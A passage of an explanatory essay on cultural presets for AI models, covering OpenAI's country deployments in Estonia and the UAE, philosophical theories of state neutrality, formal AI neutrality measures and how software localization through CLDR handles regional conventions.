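# Cultural presets for AI models, and whether a model that switches between them can be neutral

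## What a cultural preset is, and why its neutrality is in question

A cultural preset is a setting that makes an AI model follow the language, customs or values of a named culture or country. Under one country's setting, a chatbot might write the day before the month, recommend formality with superiors and give weight to parents' wishes in family matters, while under another's it might do none of this. Governments have begun to ask for such versions of leading models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has begun to supply them.

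Makers of chatbots generally want them to be neutral, at least in the sense of not pressing one worldview on people who hold another. Whether a model that switches between cultures can be neutral is a matter of dispute. A few terms are needed to follow it:

- The **maker** trains the model.
- The **operator** is the company, institution or government that deploys the model to people and configures it. OpenAI's documents say "developer".
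- The **user** is the person who talks to the deployed model, and who may not see how the operator has configured it.
- The **default** is how the model behaves when nobody has selected a preset.

One organization can fill two of these roles. OpenAI is both the maker and the operator of the ordinary ChatGPT. When a ministry of education puts a version of ChatGPT into schools, the ministry is the operator and the pupils are the users.

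### Where a preset sits

The simplest place for a preset is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator or the maker puts before the user's conversation. They might write that the model's users live in country A and that it should follow A's customs on dates, forms of address and family life. The model processes these instructions together with the user's question, so they shape every answer. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without changing the model itself, and can use one model for many countries at once, each with its own prompt.

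The other usual place for a preset is the model itself. Its maker continues to train it on examples of the answers wanted in country A, which shifts the internal numbers that determine its output. The model then needs no instruction to answer that way. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor news report, describes how OpenAI does this. Training a new model for each country would cost too much, so the company adds to the finished model through post-training, the stage after the main training run. For instance, it can improve the model's use of a local dialect through small adjustments that draw on samples of the dialect already in the original training data.

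A model literally switches presets when someone changes its system prompt, and its answers change as a result. Further training instead produces separate versions of the model, so switching means someone decides which version to deploy where.

### Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which promised partner states a customized ChatGPT "localized in their language and for their culture" (OpenAI, 2025). Nine months later, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) explained what localization would mean. The company argued that few countries can develop frontier models, so most governments want to adapt the best existing one. It listed what a model could be adapted to, including languages, accents, laws and "cultural norms and values", and said that localization may change the tone of an answer but not its facts. It also disclosed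 a pilot with students in Estonia.

That pilot belongs to AI Leap, a national programme to bring AI into Estonian schools. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes the student app as a version of ChatGPT built with OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu. When a student asks for an essay on Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes it, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and the team continuously tests it against 19 criteria for good tutoring written by Estonian educational psychologists. It can also direct a student in distress to Estonian support services. Ivo Visak, who heads AI Leap, explains in Plantera's *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer* that very general help sometimes does little for an Estonian student who needs it at once.

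The pilot has since become a national deployment:

- About 900 students tried the app between October and December 2025, and all students in the programme could use it from late January 2026. By March, Apolitical reports, 7,700 had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week.
- In May, OpenAI (2026) put the reach of its education product in Estonia at over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. The student figure is close to the number eligible, so it probably counts access rather than use.
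- In September the programme moved into vocational and basic schools, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper. Basic-school pupils do not yet get the app, which goes by the name Iti.
- Students have been lukewarm. Park (2026), in *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, a Korean summary of OpenAI's November report on education, gives a satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents. A randomized trial is under way, but the November report contains no measured effect on learning.

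Estonia mostly changed language and teaching method. This is a mild preset, but someone still had to decide what schooling is for. AI Leap commissioned an independent risk assessment from the Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu, and two of the twelve risks it identified concern culture. An app without enough grounding in the Estonian curriculum and context might threaten the language and culture. An app controlled by an external provider might also convey values that conflict with the fundamental values of the Estonian state, which the assessment calls "value drift". AI Leap now works with the Institute of the Estonian Language to check how well models fit Estonian language and culture, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026).

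The project for the United Arab Emirates goes further into politics. On the day of OpenAI's February announcement, Albergotti reported that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a ChatGPT for the country's government, tuned to local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One unnamed person involved in the work said the UAE would like the chatbot's politics to match those of the monarchy, but the details were still undecided. G42's ties to the monarchy are suggestive, since its chairman is a brother of the UAE's president and the government's national security adviser. The global ChatGPT was to remain available in the country, with notices to users where Emirati law blocks content.

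It is unclear whether the tuned version has gone into use, but the wider relationship has grown. Abu Dhabi signed several agreements with OpenAI on 2 November 2026, after the emirate's crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). The agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. The UAE is also developing its own models. In October, a university and a company in Abu Dhabi presented Jais 3, which Arafa (2026), in *Talking your language*, describes as a tool designed to master Arabic dialects.

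Other governments have comparable arrangements, at least for schools. OpenAI's education programme includes Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Trinidad and Tobago and the Italian university rectors' conference, and Singapore joined in May 2026. OpenAI promises all of them "localized AI tools for learning", but the results it reports cover uptake, teacher training and hours saved, so it is hard to tell how far these tools adapt to each culture. Elsewhere, developers build the culture into a separate model, with no switch. Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture* describes Sabiá-3, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, and BharatGen, which India's federal government launched in 2024. Indian-language text makes up 25% of BharatGen's training data, against about 0.01% in large mainstream models. But the first BharatGen language model has only 2.9 billion parameters (the internal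 numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading systems have. A government that wants both frontier capability and local norms will probably have to adapt someone else's model.

### One assistant, two countries

To see what such an adaptation does, take a single assistant deployed in two imaginary countries, A and B. The operator can choose setting A, setting B or none. Users ask four questions:

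1. What day is 03/04/2027?
2. What should I give my boss as a present?
3. Which country does the border region belong to? (Both A and B claim it.)
4. My adult daughter wants to marry without our consent. Should I stop her?

The answers below are invented, and a real preset might change fewer of them.

| Question | Setting A | Setting B | No setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 April | 4 March | Could be either; where did you see it? |
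| Gift | Something of good quality, handed over in person | Nothing costly; a card from the whole team is safer | Something small, if your workplace allows gifts |
| Region | It belongs to A, and B's claim has no basis | It belongs to B, and A's claim has no basis | Both countries claim it; here is who controls what |
| Daughter | Your consent matters. Ask her to wait, and bring in relatives she respects | The decision is hers. Tell her your worries, then stand by her | She is an adult and may choose; try to talk it through |

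Few people would object to the first row, where the setting keeps a user in A from reading the date the B way and missing an appointment. A wrong answer about the gift causes some embarrassment. The answers about the region leave users on either side of the border with opposite beliefs about the same land. The answer about the daughter may change the life of someone who is not part of the conversation and did not choose the setting.

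The last column also matters because the assistant can avoid picking a date convention by asking an extra question, but it has much less room to avoid taking a side about the daughter. "She is an adult and may choose" is a milder form of B's answer, and a parent in A would recognize it as such.

### The dispute

Defenders of presets can argue that nobody can read the date 03/04/2027 without relying on a convention, and that the same is true of many questions people ask a chatbot, such as how to address a superior, what a present signifies, or who has a say in a marriage. The model has to follow somebody's practice. If every user gets the same practice, it will be the one that prevails in the training text and among the people who tuned the model. Communications of the ACM reports that the widely available models lean towards US and European languages and cultures. Visak makes a similar point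 about politics and values when he tells Plantera that "this technology is the face of its makers". Removing the presets would therefore leave every user with the same cultural setting and no way to change it.

The switch looks even-handed by comparison. The assistant's answer can be written as *f*(*q*, *s*), where *q* is the question, *s* is the setting and *f* is the rule that turns the two into an answer. The rule favours neither A nor B, since exchanging their names throughout leaves it unchanged and only swaps the answers. Parents in A get help on A's terms and parents in B get help on B's, with the same care. Similarly, an interpreter who works for both delegations at a negotiation has not joined either of them. This is the case for adaptive neutrality, the claim that a system stays neutral among worldviews while its behaviour changes with the selected preset.

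Critics reply that each user sees the output of *f* under only one setting. The parent in A receives *f*(*q*, A), which advises making the daughter wait, and may well act on it. It doesn't help the daughter that a stranger in B would have received the opposite advice, and two opposite biases don't make the model impartial. Selecting no setting doesn't solve the problem, because the answer in the table's last column also takes a position on the daughter. Critics conclude that every setting takes a stance, and that the symmetry defenders point to is visible only to someone comparing the answers from outside both countries.

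The criticism also applies to the list of settings. Somebody decided that they would be A and B. There is no setting for the people of the disputed region, who may want to belong to neither country, or for citizens of A who think about marriage as most people in B do. OpenAI, for example, says that it selects its partner countries, and it presented the original programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", in coordination with the US government and as an alternative to authoritarian versions. Whatever the merits of that aim, it is a preference among political outlooks, and it affects who gets a setting. Somebody also has to write each setting, and if the report about the UAE is right, a government with an interest in the answers would write the one used there.

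Defenders have a fair response to much of this. Missing settings can be added and badly written ones rewritten, so these flaws don't count against switches as such. Defenders can also argue that no assistant could meet the critics' standard. If every preset is a stance, and so are the default and the choice of which presets to offer, then the complaint gives an operator no reason to prefer one design to another.

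A critic can agree that no assistant could pass and conclude that companies and governments should stop describing any of them as neutral. The label matters because a parent who thinks the assistant is a neutral adviser is likely to give its answer about the daughter more weight than the same words from an uncle. The two sides could agree on every cell of the table and still disagree about the label, because one judges neutrality by the rule that produces the answers and the other by the answer a particular person receives.

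## Stating which kind of neutrality is claimed

Political philosophers have argued about neutrality since the 1970s, when several of them proposed that a liberal state should be neutral between its citizens' religions and ways of life. Almost any law makes some ways of life easier than others, so they had to say what a neutral state keeps equal. It might be the state's reasons, the help it gives, or how each way of life fares. An assistant can likewise be neutral in one of these respects but not another, so anyone who calls a preset neutral has to say which kind of neutrality they mean.

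### Procedure, aim and effect

Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, a book that the American philosopher first published in 1993, separates three kinds:

- An arrangement has **neutrality of procedure** if people can justify it without appealing to moral values at all, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency.
- It has **neutrality of aim** if nobody intends it to favour a particular "comprehensive doctrine", meaning a whole outlook on life and on right and wrong.
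- It has **neutrality of effect** if it makes nobody more likely to take up one such outlook than another.

Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory of justice. He disclaimed neutrality of procedure, because the theory rests on substantive ideas about fairness and about citizens as free and equal. He also gave up neutrality of effect. A country's schools and other institutions always affect which ways of life thrive, and Dai and Xiao (2025) report in *Embracing Contradiction* that he thought it "futile" to try to counteract this. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state and suppressing its rivals will die out under a free constitution, but Rawls denied that this alone wrongs its believers, since no society has room for every way of life.

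Defenders of presets who point to a rule *f* that treats A and B alike are claiming neutrality of procedure. Impartiality justifies giving B whatever A gets, but it doesn't explain why the rule should follow countries rather than religions, families or the user's stated wishes. Any explanation will bring in a view about what matters to people. Neutrality of aim depends on who orders and writes the settings, and why. No operator can promise neutrality of effect, because a setting that works will probably help A's customs last longer than they would under one worldwide default, and without the setting other customs gain.

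### Equal help, compared with what?

The philosopher Joseph Raz defined neutrality more strictly and argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that no state could achieve it. Iwasa (2010) sets out and defends his argument in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. On Raz's definition, being neutral between two parties means helping or hindering them equally, and doing so because the equality matters. Applied to ways of life, this covers both people's chances of living by the ideals they already have and their likelihood of adopting one ideal over another. The second would matter a good deal for an assistant in schools.

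Raz's main example is a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, neither of which trades with Uruguay. Suppose Uruguay could supply something useful to both armies that only one of them lacks. If withholding it counts as hindering that side, Uruguay has to start supplying it to stay neutral. Yet most people would say a country stops being neutral if it starts sending military supplies to one side after the fighting has begun. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline used to judge help and hindrance, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is whatever help the two sides could rationally have expected when they went to war. Iwasa answers that rational expectations vary with people's starting assumptions.

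Much of the dispute over presets is about which baseline to compare them with. A parent in A who uses setting A gets more help in upholding A's customs than they would with no assistant. But if the alternative is a default that leans towards B's customs, setting A only offsets the disadvantage that default creates. Critics tend to assume the first baseline and defenders the second, and neither is obviously wrong.

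Raz also distinguished narrow neutrality, which covers only the things that the parties want because of their conflict, from comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything relevant to the conflict. A country that sells weapons to one army breaks narrow neutrality, while a country that only keeps selling that army food breaks comprehensive neutrality alone. Raz thought that only comprehensive neutrality would be adequate in a contest between ways of life, because such a contest involves the whole of life. Sadurski thought that people could settle many of these disputes separately, such as whether to ban obscene books. A test that checks presets one question at a time follows Sadurski, but it may miss how small leanings could add up when an assistant helps the same family with homework, news and marriage.

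Raz allowed that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, cite this to justify looking for approximations. Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. However, the relevant heading in *The Morality of Freedom* refers only to the impossibility of "strict" political neutrality, which favours the milder reading that approximation is possible. The two readings are partly compatible. Once people agree on a baseline, one policy can come closer to equal help than another, but without a baseline "closer" has no settled meaning. An operator who says that a preset makes an assistant more neutral should therefore also say what the comparison is with.

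Raz didn't regret the result. As his former student Steven Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Raz was a perfectionist, someone who believes the state has a duty to actively promote the good of its subjects. A perfectionist operator would ask what advice would be best for the family instead of asking which country the parents live in.

### Neutrality of treatment

Patten, a political theorist at Princeton, agrees that neutrality of effect is unachievable, since even basic liberties make life harder for people with unpopular ways of living. But he doesn't think neutral intentions are enough either. In *Liberal Neutrality*, he imagines legislators who give the majority's religion official status because they expect this to make the state more effective. They have no opinion on whether the religion is true, so their intentions are neutral, yet an official church is one of the plainest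 cases of a state taking sides. Similarly, a company could tune an assistant to a monarchy's politics because the contract paid well, while having no view about monarchy. The company's intentions would be neutral, but few people would call the assistant neutral.

So Patten looks at the policy itself, rather than the intentions behind it or its effects. A state shows neutrality of treatment when it gives rival ways of life equivalent help or hindrance, whatever the results. Suppose a town opens a field to any team sport. Many softball players turn up, but the few cricket lovers can't get a game together. The town still treated both groups neutrally, because it gave them the same right to use the field. A state that taxed the goods needed for one way of life at 15% and those needed for its rival at 25% would treat them unequally, even if the tax changed nobody's behaviour.

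A state can achieve this kind of neutrality in three general ways. It can avoid intervening and apply the same rules to everyone. It can provide things that nearly everybody uses, such as a fire service. Or it can provide different things for different groups, such as a skateboard park for some and squash courts for others, with roughly comparable support for each. Patten calls this last strategy evenhandedness. A pair of presets is an example, whereas an assistant that offers no cultural help and waits for users to explain their customs follows the first strategy.

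The political theorist Joseph Carens had already used the word "even-handed" in *Culture, Citizenship, and Community* (2000). A state that tries to help no culture still has to work in some language and close its offices on some holidays, usually the majority's. Carens concludes that fairness requires the state to attend to each culture's claims and give them appropriate support. Leyva (2021), in *Le principe de neutralité comme justification des exemptions religieuses*, similarly divides supporters of "benign neglect" from liberal multiculturalists, and places Patten's view apart from both. Carens and Patten could approve of many of the same policies, but Patten calls even-handed support a form of neutrality, while Carens thinks fairness requires it because neutrality towards culture isn't possible.

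Neutrality of treatment is hard to apply in practice because it requires measuring help without looking at its results. Patten gives the example of a philanthropist who donates the same sum to two projects, whether or not they then do equally well. Cultural help from an assistant doesn't come in units the way money does. An operator could count hours of work, local experts consulted or examples written, and make these equal for A and B. But if the model had learned from far more of B's text, setting A would still give clumsier advice. People in A could reasonably say that the unequal treatment began during training, before anyone wrote a preset. Whether they are right again depends on the baseline.

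Patten also limits who is owed neutral treatment. He grounds neutrality in what he calls a fair opportunity for self-determination, the chance to live by the outlook one actually holds, so a person who wants to deny that chance to others can't demand neutral treatment on that basis. For outlooks within the limit, the state has a weighty reason to be neutral, especially in matters such as religion, culture and family, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. An assistant in A could therefore help parents explain their wishes to their daughter and still be neutral in Patten's sense, but the parents couldn't demand its help in stopping a marriage she wants, because that would deny her the same opportunity.

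### Two definitions that a tester can apply

Fisher and colleagues list eight ways to approximate neutrality in AI and give each a formal definition. Two of them concern how one system treats different users. Let *M* be the model, *x* a question, and *M*(*x*|*K*) the answer that the model gives when it has data *K*, for instance about the user's location. Uniform neutrality requires that for two different sets of data *K* and *L*,

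*M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*).

Someone who asks where to register to vote should get an equally informative answer in a conservative state and a liberal one. Neutrality can also apply across topics, so a model that expresses a sentiment about Donald Trump should express a similar one about Barack Obama.

Under reflective neutrality, by contrast, the system uses a model *M*ⱼ with outlook *j* to answer every user *U*ⱼ who has that outlook. The name comes from therapists who stay neutral by repeating a patient's thoughts back to them. A company could match the model to each user by retraining a small share of its parameters, or more cheaply by using a separate system prompt for each user.

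No assistant can satisfy both definitions on a question where outlooks matter. Suppose users *j* and *k* disagree, so that the answers fitting their outlooks, *M*ⱼ(*x*) and *M*ₖ(*x*), differ. Reflective neutrality requires giving each user the fitting answer, and uniform neutrality forbids it. Dai and Xiao call this clash intra-concept inconsistency, where several measures are meant to capture one idea but no model can meet them all outside trivial cases. They would keep all the measures anyway, because each one reflects something people mean by the word. That is good advice for testing, but in advertising it would let a company call its product neutral for passing any one of them.

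Here is how the settings A and B do on the four questions, with neutrality of treatment added for comparison:

| Question | Uniform neutrality | Reflective neutrality | Neutrality of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Fails | Holds for users who write dates the local way | Holds |
| Gift | Fails | Holds for users who follow local office customs | Holds if both settings draw on equally good knowledge |
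| Region | Fails | Holds for users who accept their own country's claim | Holds between A and B, but the region's own people get nothing comparable |
| Daughter | Fails | Holds for parents who share the setting's view of marriage | Holds between A and B, unless the advice helps parents to overrule her |

If switching from A to B changes the answer to a question in substance, the model by definition fails uniform neutrality on that question, because *M*(*x*|A) and *M*(*x*|B) are not approximately equal. No other feature of the preset can change that. Such a failure can be harmless, as with the date, where the user has left something unsaid. If the question specified that the day comes first, both settings would answer 3 April. Adding "by the customs of A" to the question about the daughter would also bring the answers together, but the model would then be reporting what people in A believe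 instead of giving advice. Raz would have called such a report a detached statement.

An assistant with no setting passes the test on all four questions because everyone gets the same reply, even though its reply about the daughter leans towards B. An assistant that told every user that the region belongs to A would also pass if testers varied only the user. Testers would catch this bias by varying the topic and comparing how the assistant treats A's claim with how it treats B's. Fisher and colleagues accept that a uniform answer can still be biased.

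Reflective neutrality adapts to the individual user, while a national preset matches the typical user its designers had in mind, so people in A who disagree with the majority get the majority's answer. Under full reflective neutrality, the assistant would tell the father why his daughter should wait and, if she asked, tell the daughter why she needn't. It is debatable whether this is neutrality or flattery. Fisher and colleagues rate the approach well for usefulness and user control but poorly for safety and fairness, because it may reinforce people's biases and shield them from other views.

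Their experiments also show that one added line can make a model's answers one-sided. They put 150 political questions to several models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o set out several viewpoints in 99% of its answers. When the researchers added a line asking for the view of a US Republican or a US Democrat, the figure fell to 16%, and in the other 84% the model took a side and said whose side it was. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and in a small sample from the one-sided prompts, two human raters agreed with about three-quarters of its labels. The models are old now, but the result suggests a fairly easy way to improve presets, which is to have the model state whose view it is giving. For example, it could write "A's government regards it as part of A" instead of "It belongs to A".

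### What the impossibility arguments defeat

Political neutrality in AI is impossible, according to that paper's title. Distinguishing the kinds of neutrality is still useful, because the paper's several arguments are not all against the same kind.

One argument against neutrality is that the ideal already endorses particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Iwasa argues similarly, quoting the legal scholar Michael Perry, who holds that neutral politics competes with theocratic and Stalinist politics and has no neutral justification of its own. This seems right, and it rules out neutrality of procedure, but not the other kinds. Patten points out that people often have partisan reasons for being neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden, and it would still be neutral in the quarrel. *State Neutrality and Controversial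 Values in On Liberty* distinguishes first-level neutrality, which is neutrality between ways of life, from second-level neutrality, which is neutrality in the justification. On the philosopher Charles Larmore's reading, John Stuart Mill's principles had only the first, because he defended them by appeal to individuality, which not everyone values. A preset can be neutral in the same limited way, and Fisher and colleagues grant that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept values like tolerance.

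They argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, since moderate views are also a political position. Iwasa illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that people want different amounts of some good, and that too much is as unwelcome as too little. One person wants −4 and another wants 6. The state can provide 1, which is 5 away from each. If a third person wants exactly 1, providing 1 favours that person, and no other amount is equally far from all three. The state could provide 1,000, which is 1,004, 994 and 999 away from what they want. Those distances are nearly equal in proportion, but that amount is useless to everybody. Similarly, an assistant that refuses to discuss marriage treats people with different views of it nearly equally, but helps none of them with the subject.

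This is a good argument against a single compromise answer, including the one about the daughter in the "no setting" column. It is a much weaker argument against presets, because an assistant with two settings can give −4 to one user and 6 to the other instead of a midpoint. But the same problem arises within each country, where one setting has to serve people who want different things.

The third argument is that doing nothing favours the stronger side. Raz borrowed an example of this from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children appeal to their father in a dispute, and he knows that the older one will win if he stays out of it or helps both equally. Fisher and colleagues use the thought to show that inaction can't be neutral. Raz concluded instead that the father is neutral and that his neutrality is unfair to the younger child. On his reading, equal help is still a kind of neutrality,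 but there is sometimes reason not to want it. The example does defeat claims to neutrality of effect, along with the idea that an operator can avoid influencing anyone by offering no presets. If the default leans towards the cultures with the most training text, declining to offer a setting for A leaves their advantage in place.

The remaining arguments concern measurement and engineering. Fisher and colleagues note that nobody can fully know a policy's consequences in advance or read a decision-maker's true intentions, which makes neutrality of effect and of aim hard to verify. Models are in one respect easier to examine than legislatures, because a tester can put the same question to a model under two settings as often as needed. This makes uniform neutrality checkable. Much of what goes into a preset is also on record. Fisher and colleagues add that human data carry human biases and that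 a model balanced on average may still give a slanted answer on a particular day. That rules out perfect sameness, but their definition asks only for approximate sameness.

### Is a menu of cultures a liberal idea?

Even a perfectly even-handed set of presets is open to an objection. Offering cultures as a list of options treats them as things of the same kind, which people may reasonably choose between. Liberals find this natural, but people whose religion claims universal truth do not. A believer who holds that God requires everyone to have their parents' consent to marry would think that setting B gives false guidance to people who need the truth. The same believer can agree with all the guidance in setting A and still object that making it a setting turns a commandment into a local custom.

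The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar complaint about Rawls in 1973. He argued that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point assumed that the best thing for people is to pursue their own paths unimpeded, which is an individualist's idea of the good life. Sandel (1994), in *Political Liberalism*, a review of Rawls's book of the same title, uses the 1858 debates over slavery between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas as an example. Douglas wanted the national government to set aside the question of whether slavery was wrong and let each territory decide for itself, in effect giving each territory its own preset. Sandel asks how a political liberalism that sets moral doctrines aside could have opposed him. A liberal can answer that slavery violates the equal freedom of citizens, but that answer rules out some options for moral reasons.

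The best reply has two parts, and Patten supplies one of them. He treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, meaning that it follows from more basic values that are not themselves neutral, so it is no objection to his account that those basic values are liberal. Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, questions whether neutrality of treatment can do without something neutral at a more basic level. The worry is fair, because Patten has so far given people who reject his basic values no reason to accept the neutrality he derives from them.

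Rawls looks for such a reason inside the believer's own outlook. A religious person may conclude that tolerance marks the limits God has set to human liberty. Rawls's example is the Islamic legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, who argues that Muhammad's earlier teachings in Mecca are the permanent message of Islam, while his later ones in Medina suited seventh-century conditions. On that interpretation, Islamic law supports constitutional government, religious freedom and the equality of men and women. A secular citizen can support the same constitution for different reasons.

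Believers could accept a menu of presets in this spirit if they see it as fair terms for sharing a technology with people who disagree. Those terms also protect their fellow believers in countries where they are a minority. Believers can accept the menu without agreeing that the truth about marriage changes at the border. It helps if the operator presents the menu as fair terms and doesn't imply that each answer is true in its own country, a view of truth that most religions reject.

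Some people will still refuse. Rawls concedes in *Public Reason Revisited*, one of his last essays, that those who want politics to follow the whole truth as they see it will reject his approach. An operator can't be neutral towards them by improving the menu of presets. The menu objection therefore succeeds against a claim of neutrality among all worldviews, but an operator could still claim neutrality among people who are willing to let others have a different setting.

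### From states to companies

All of these philosophers were writing mainly about governments, and a good part of their reasoning depends on coercion. Patten objects to a town using general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse ground, while providing nothing comparable for other interests, because this forces people who don't care for lacrosse to pay for those who do. A private club that did the same with its members' fees would wrong nobody. He says the government's reason for neutrality doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. Rawls holds that principles of political justice govern a society's main institutions and don't apply directly to the internal life of churches, universities or business firms, so a church need not elect its bishops. On either view, a company could presumably sell an openly Catholic or royalist assistant, much as publishers sell books with a point of view.

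Fisher and colleagues say that the principles about whether neutrality is possible and desirable also apply to AI developers. This is convincing for the definitions of neutrality, since a tester can check for equal help or equal answers no matter who provides them. But a duty to be neutral needs a further argument, and they mention as one consideration against it that private companies have free speech rights in the United States.

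When a government is the operator, as in Estonia's schools or the reported project for the UAE, the state's duties apply directly and the company is its contractor. A pupil can't easily switch to another school system's assistant, and taxpayers who dislike the preset still help pay for it.

For an ordinary commercial assistant, much depends on whether people can leave. Fisher and colleagues' definition of neutrality through diversity fits this case. A market of *n* systems meets it if their answers to a question *x* vary by more than a threshold *k*, Var({*M*ᵢ(*x*)}) > *k*, so that users can compare slanted assistants or pick one that suits them. Somebody has to choose *k*. In 2025, Fisher and colleagues judged that no such market had yet emerged, because most models leaned in the same liberal direction. Leaving one assistant for another with the same leaning achieves little. People also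 need to know that there is a preset before they can decide to avoid it, and the daughter, who may never have used the assistant, cannot leave it.

A company with no duty to be neutral can still mislead people by claiming to be. An operator could avoid this by saying something narrower, for example that equally qualified people put equal work into A and B, and that the answers about marriage differ between them.

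## Sorting what a preset changes, with lessons from software localization

An operator who wants to tell users which answers differ between settings A and B must first sort the differences, because a changed date order needs different treatment from changed advice about marriage. Software companies have done part of this sorting for decades. They adapt spreadsheets, phones and maps to the user's country, usually without being accused of taking sides. A few of these adaptations did cause diplomatic rows, which help show where a setting becomes political.

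### How software adapts to a country

W3C's *Localization vs. Internationalization*, a guide from the web's main standards body, defines localization as adapting a product to the language, culture and other requirements of a particular market. The guide's list of things to adapt starts with number formats and currencies but also includes legal requirements, images that might offend, and whether people expect to learn alone or in groups.

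To localize software, programmers first take the text and formats out of the code. NLnet's *Best Practices l10n i18n* gives an example in which the words "Keyboard shortcuts" are replaced with the call getMessage(locale, "Keyboard shortcuts"), which fetches the phrase in the user's language. The locale is a code for language and region, such as en-GB for British English or es-419 for Latin American Spanish. The program uses it to look up phrases, date patterns and sorting rules in tables of data.

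Translators write a product's own phrases, but much of the other localized content comes from the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), a shared database run by the Unicode Consortium, which also standardizes the characters that computers use. The Consortium's *UTW Workshop CLDR and Survey Tool*, a presentation for contributors, counts 311 language files and 1,067 locale files. The specification for these files, the Consortium's *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)* (2025), treats a locale as an identifier for preferences that many people share. It notes that a website's operators might also want to record a user's religion or party affiliation, but CLDR covers only what basic services need.

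Here is how a program displays 3 April 2027 to a user in Jersey, an island in the English Channel:

1. The program holds the date in a neutral form, 2027-04-03. The user's phone supplies the locale en_JE, English as used in Jersey.
2. The program looks for a short date pattern under en_JE. The Unicode Consortium's file for Jersey contains one, dd/MM/y.
3. The program replaces dd with a two-digit day, MM with a two-digit month and y with the year, and leaves the slashes alone.
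4. The screen shows 03/04/2027.

For a user in the United States, the program finds the pattern for general English instead. The Unicode Consortium's *Date/Time Patterns* gives that pattern as M/d/yy, so the screen shows 4/3/27.

The assistant in countries A and B has the reverse problem. The program in Jersey started with a known date, whereas the assistant sees only "03/04/2027" and has to infer the date. It reads the day first under setting A and the month first under setting B. Following the setting is better than guessing at random, but a user in A may have copied the date from a letter posted in B, so evidence in the conversation should override even a format setting.

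Formats can also affect more than appearance. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a search for all customers with names between "Abbot, Cosmo" and "Arnold, James". Two systems that sort names differently will return different lists of customers.

### Who settles the entries

The Unicode Consortium's *CLDR Process* explains how the consortium sets regional conventions, such as putting the day first in Jersey dates. Contributors propose values in an online survey tool and vote on one another's proposals. The consortium expects them to speak the language and live in the country, and it encourages national standards bodies to take part.

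A reviewer from an organization that participates fully in CLDR's technical committee has 6 votes, a reviewer from another organization has 4, and a guest has 1. Each organization counts once per entry, with the weight of its strongest voter. People without an organization are all treated as guests from a single "unaffiliated" one, so on a literal reading of the rules a hundred of them share one vote. Counting each organization once helps prevent "deck-stacking", which the Unicode Consortium's notes on changing the system mention as the drawback of giving one organization several votes.

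In a well-established locale, the leading value wins full approval if it has more votes than the runner-up and at least 8 in total. In other locales, the minimum is 4. Suppose a phone maker on the committee (6 votes) and a university (4) want dd/MM/y in country A, while a language society (4) and two hundred unaffiliated speakers (1 in total) want d.M.y. Then dd/MM/y wins approval by 10 votes to 5. A value approved in an earlier release stays in place until another value wins approval, and the committee can overrule any result.

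This process doesn't give everyone an equal vote, but it works tolerably because most entries have an answer that any local speaker can recognize, and because CLDR can store rival practices. It offers both German sorting orders, one used in dictionaries and the other in phone books. Local speakers couldn't so easily check entries about how to treat an adult daughter, and the two hundred speakers might be the people who mattered most.

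### When a locale has no entry

Most regional files contain only what differs from a more general file. If en_US has no value for something, the program looks in en, then in a file called root, which is the closest CLDR comes to having no setting. The consortium keeps root free of any particular language or country "wherever possible".

Even so, root suits some users better than others. Its sorting order happens to be right for English, so English needs no sorting entry of its own. Swedish puts å, ä and ö after z, so without its own entry, Swedish users would see words in the wrong order.

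A gap can also leave people with another country's customs. In *Regression in 1.13?*, a forum thread about a toolkit for building web pages, a developer complains that a page set to British English was inserting dates in American format. The developer found that the British file contained no date formats, so the program had presumably used the general English ones, which are American. Jersey's file avoids this by naming a different parent, en_001, an international version of English.

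If a program has no data at all for a language, it may try the system's default language before root. The consortium makes an exception for sorting, because otherwise a Swedish system with no data for Akan, a Ghanaian language, would sort Akan words by Swedish rules.

Developers can trace each of these steps, which is how the one in the forum found the fault. An assistant under setting A will also encounter subjects the setting doesn't cover, but it falls back on whatever its training made likely. There is no parent file to inspect, and the user sees no sign of the gap.

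### Adapting more than formats

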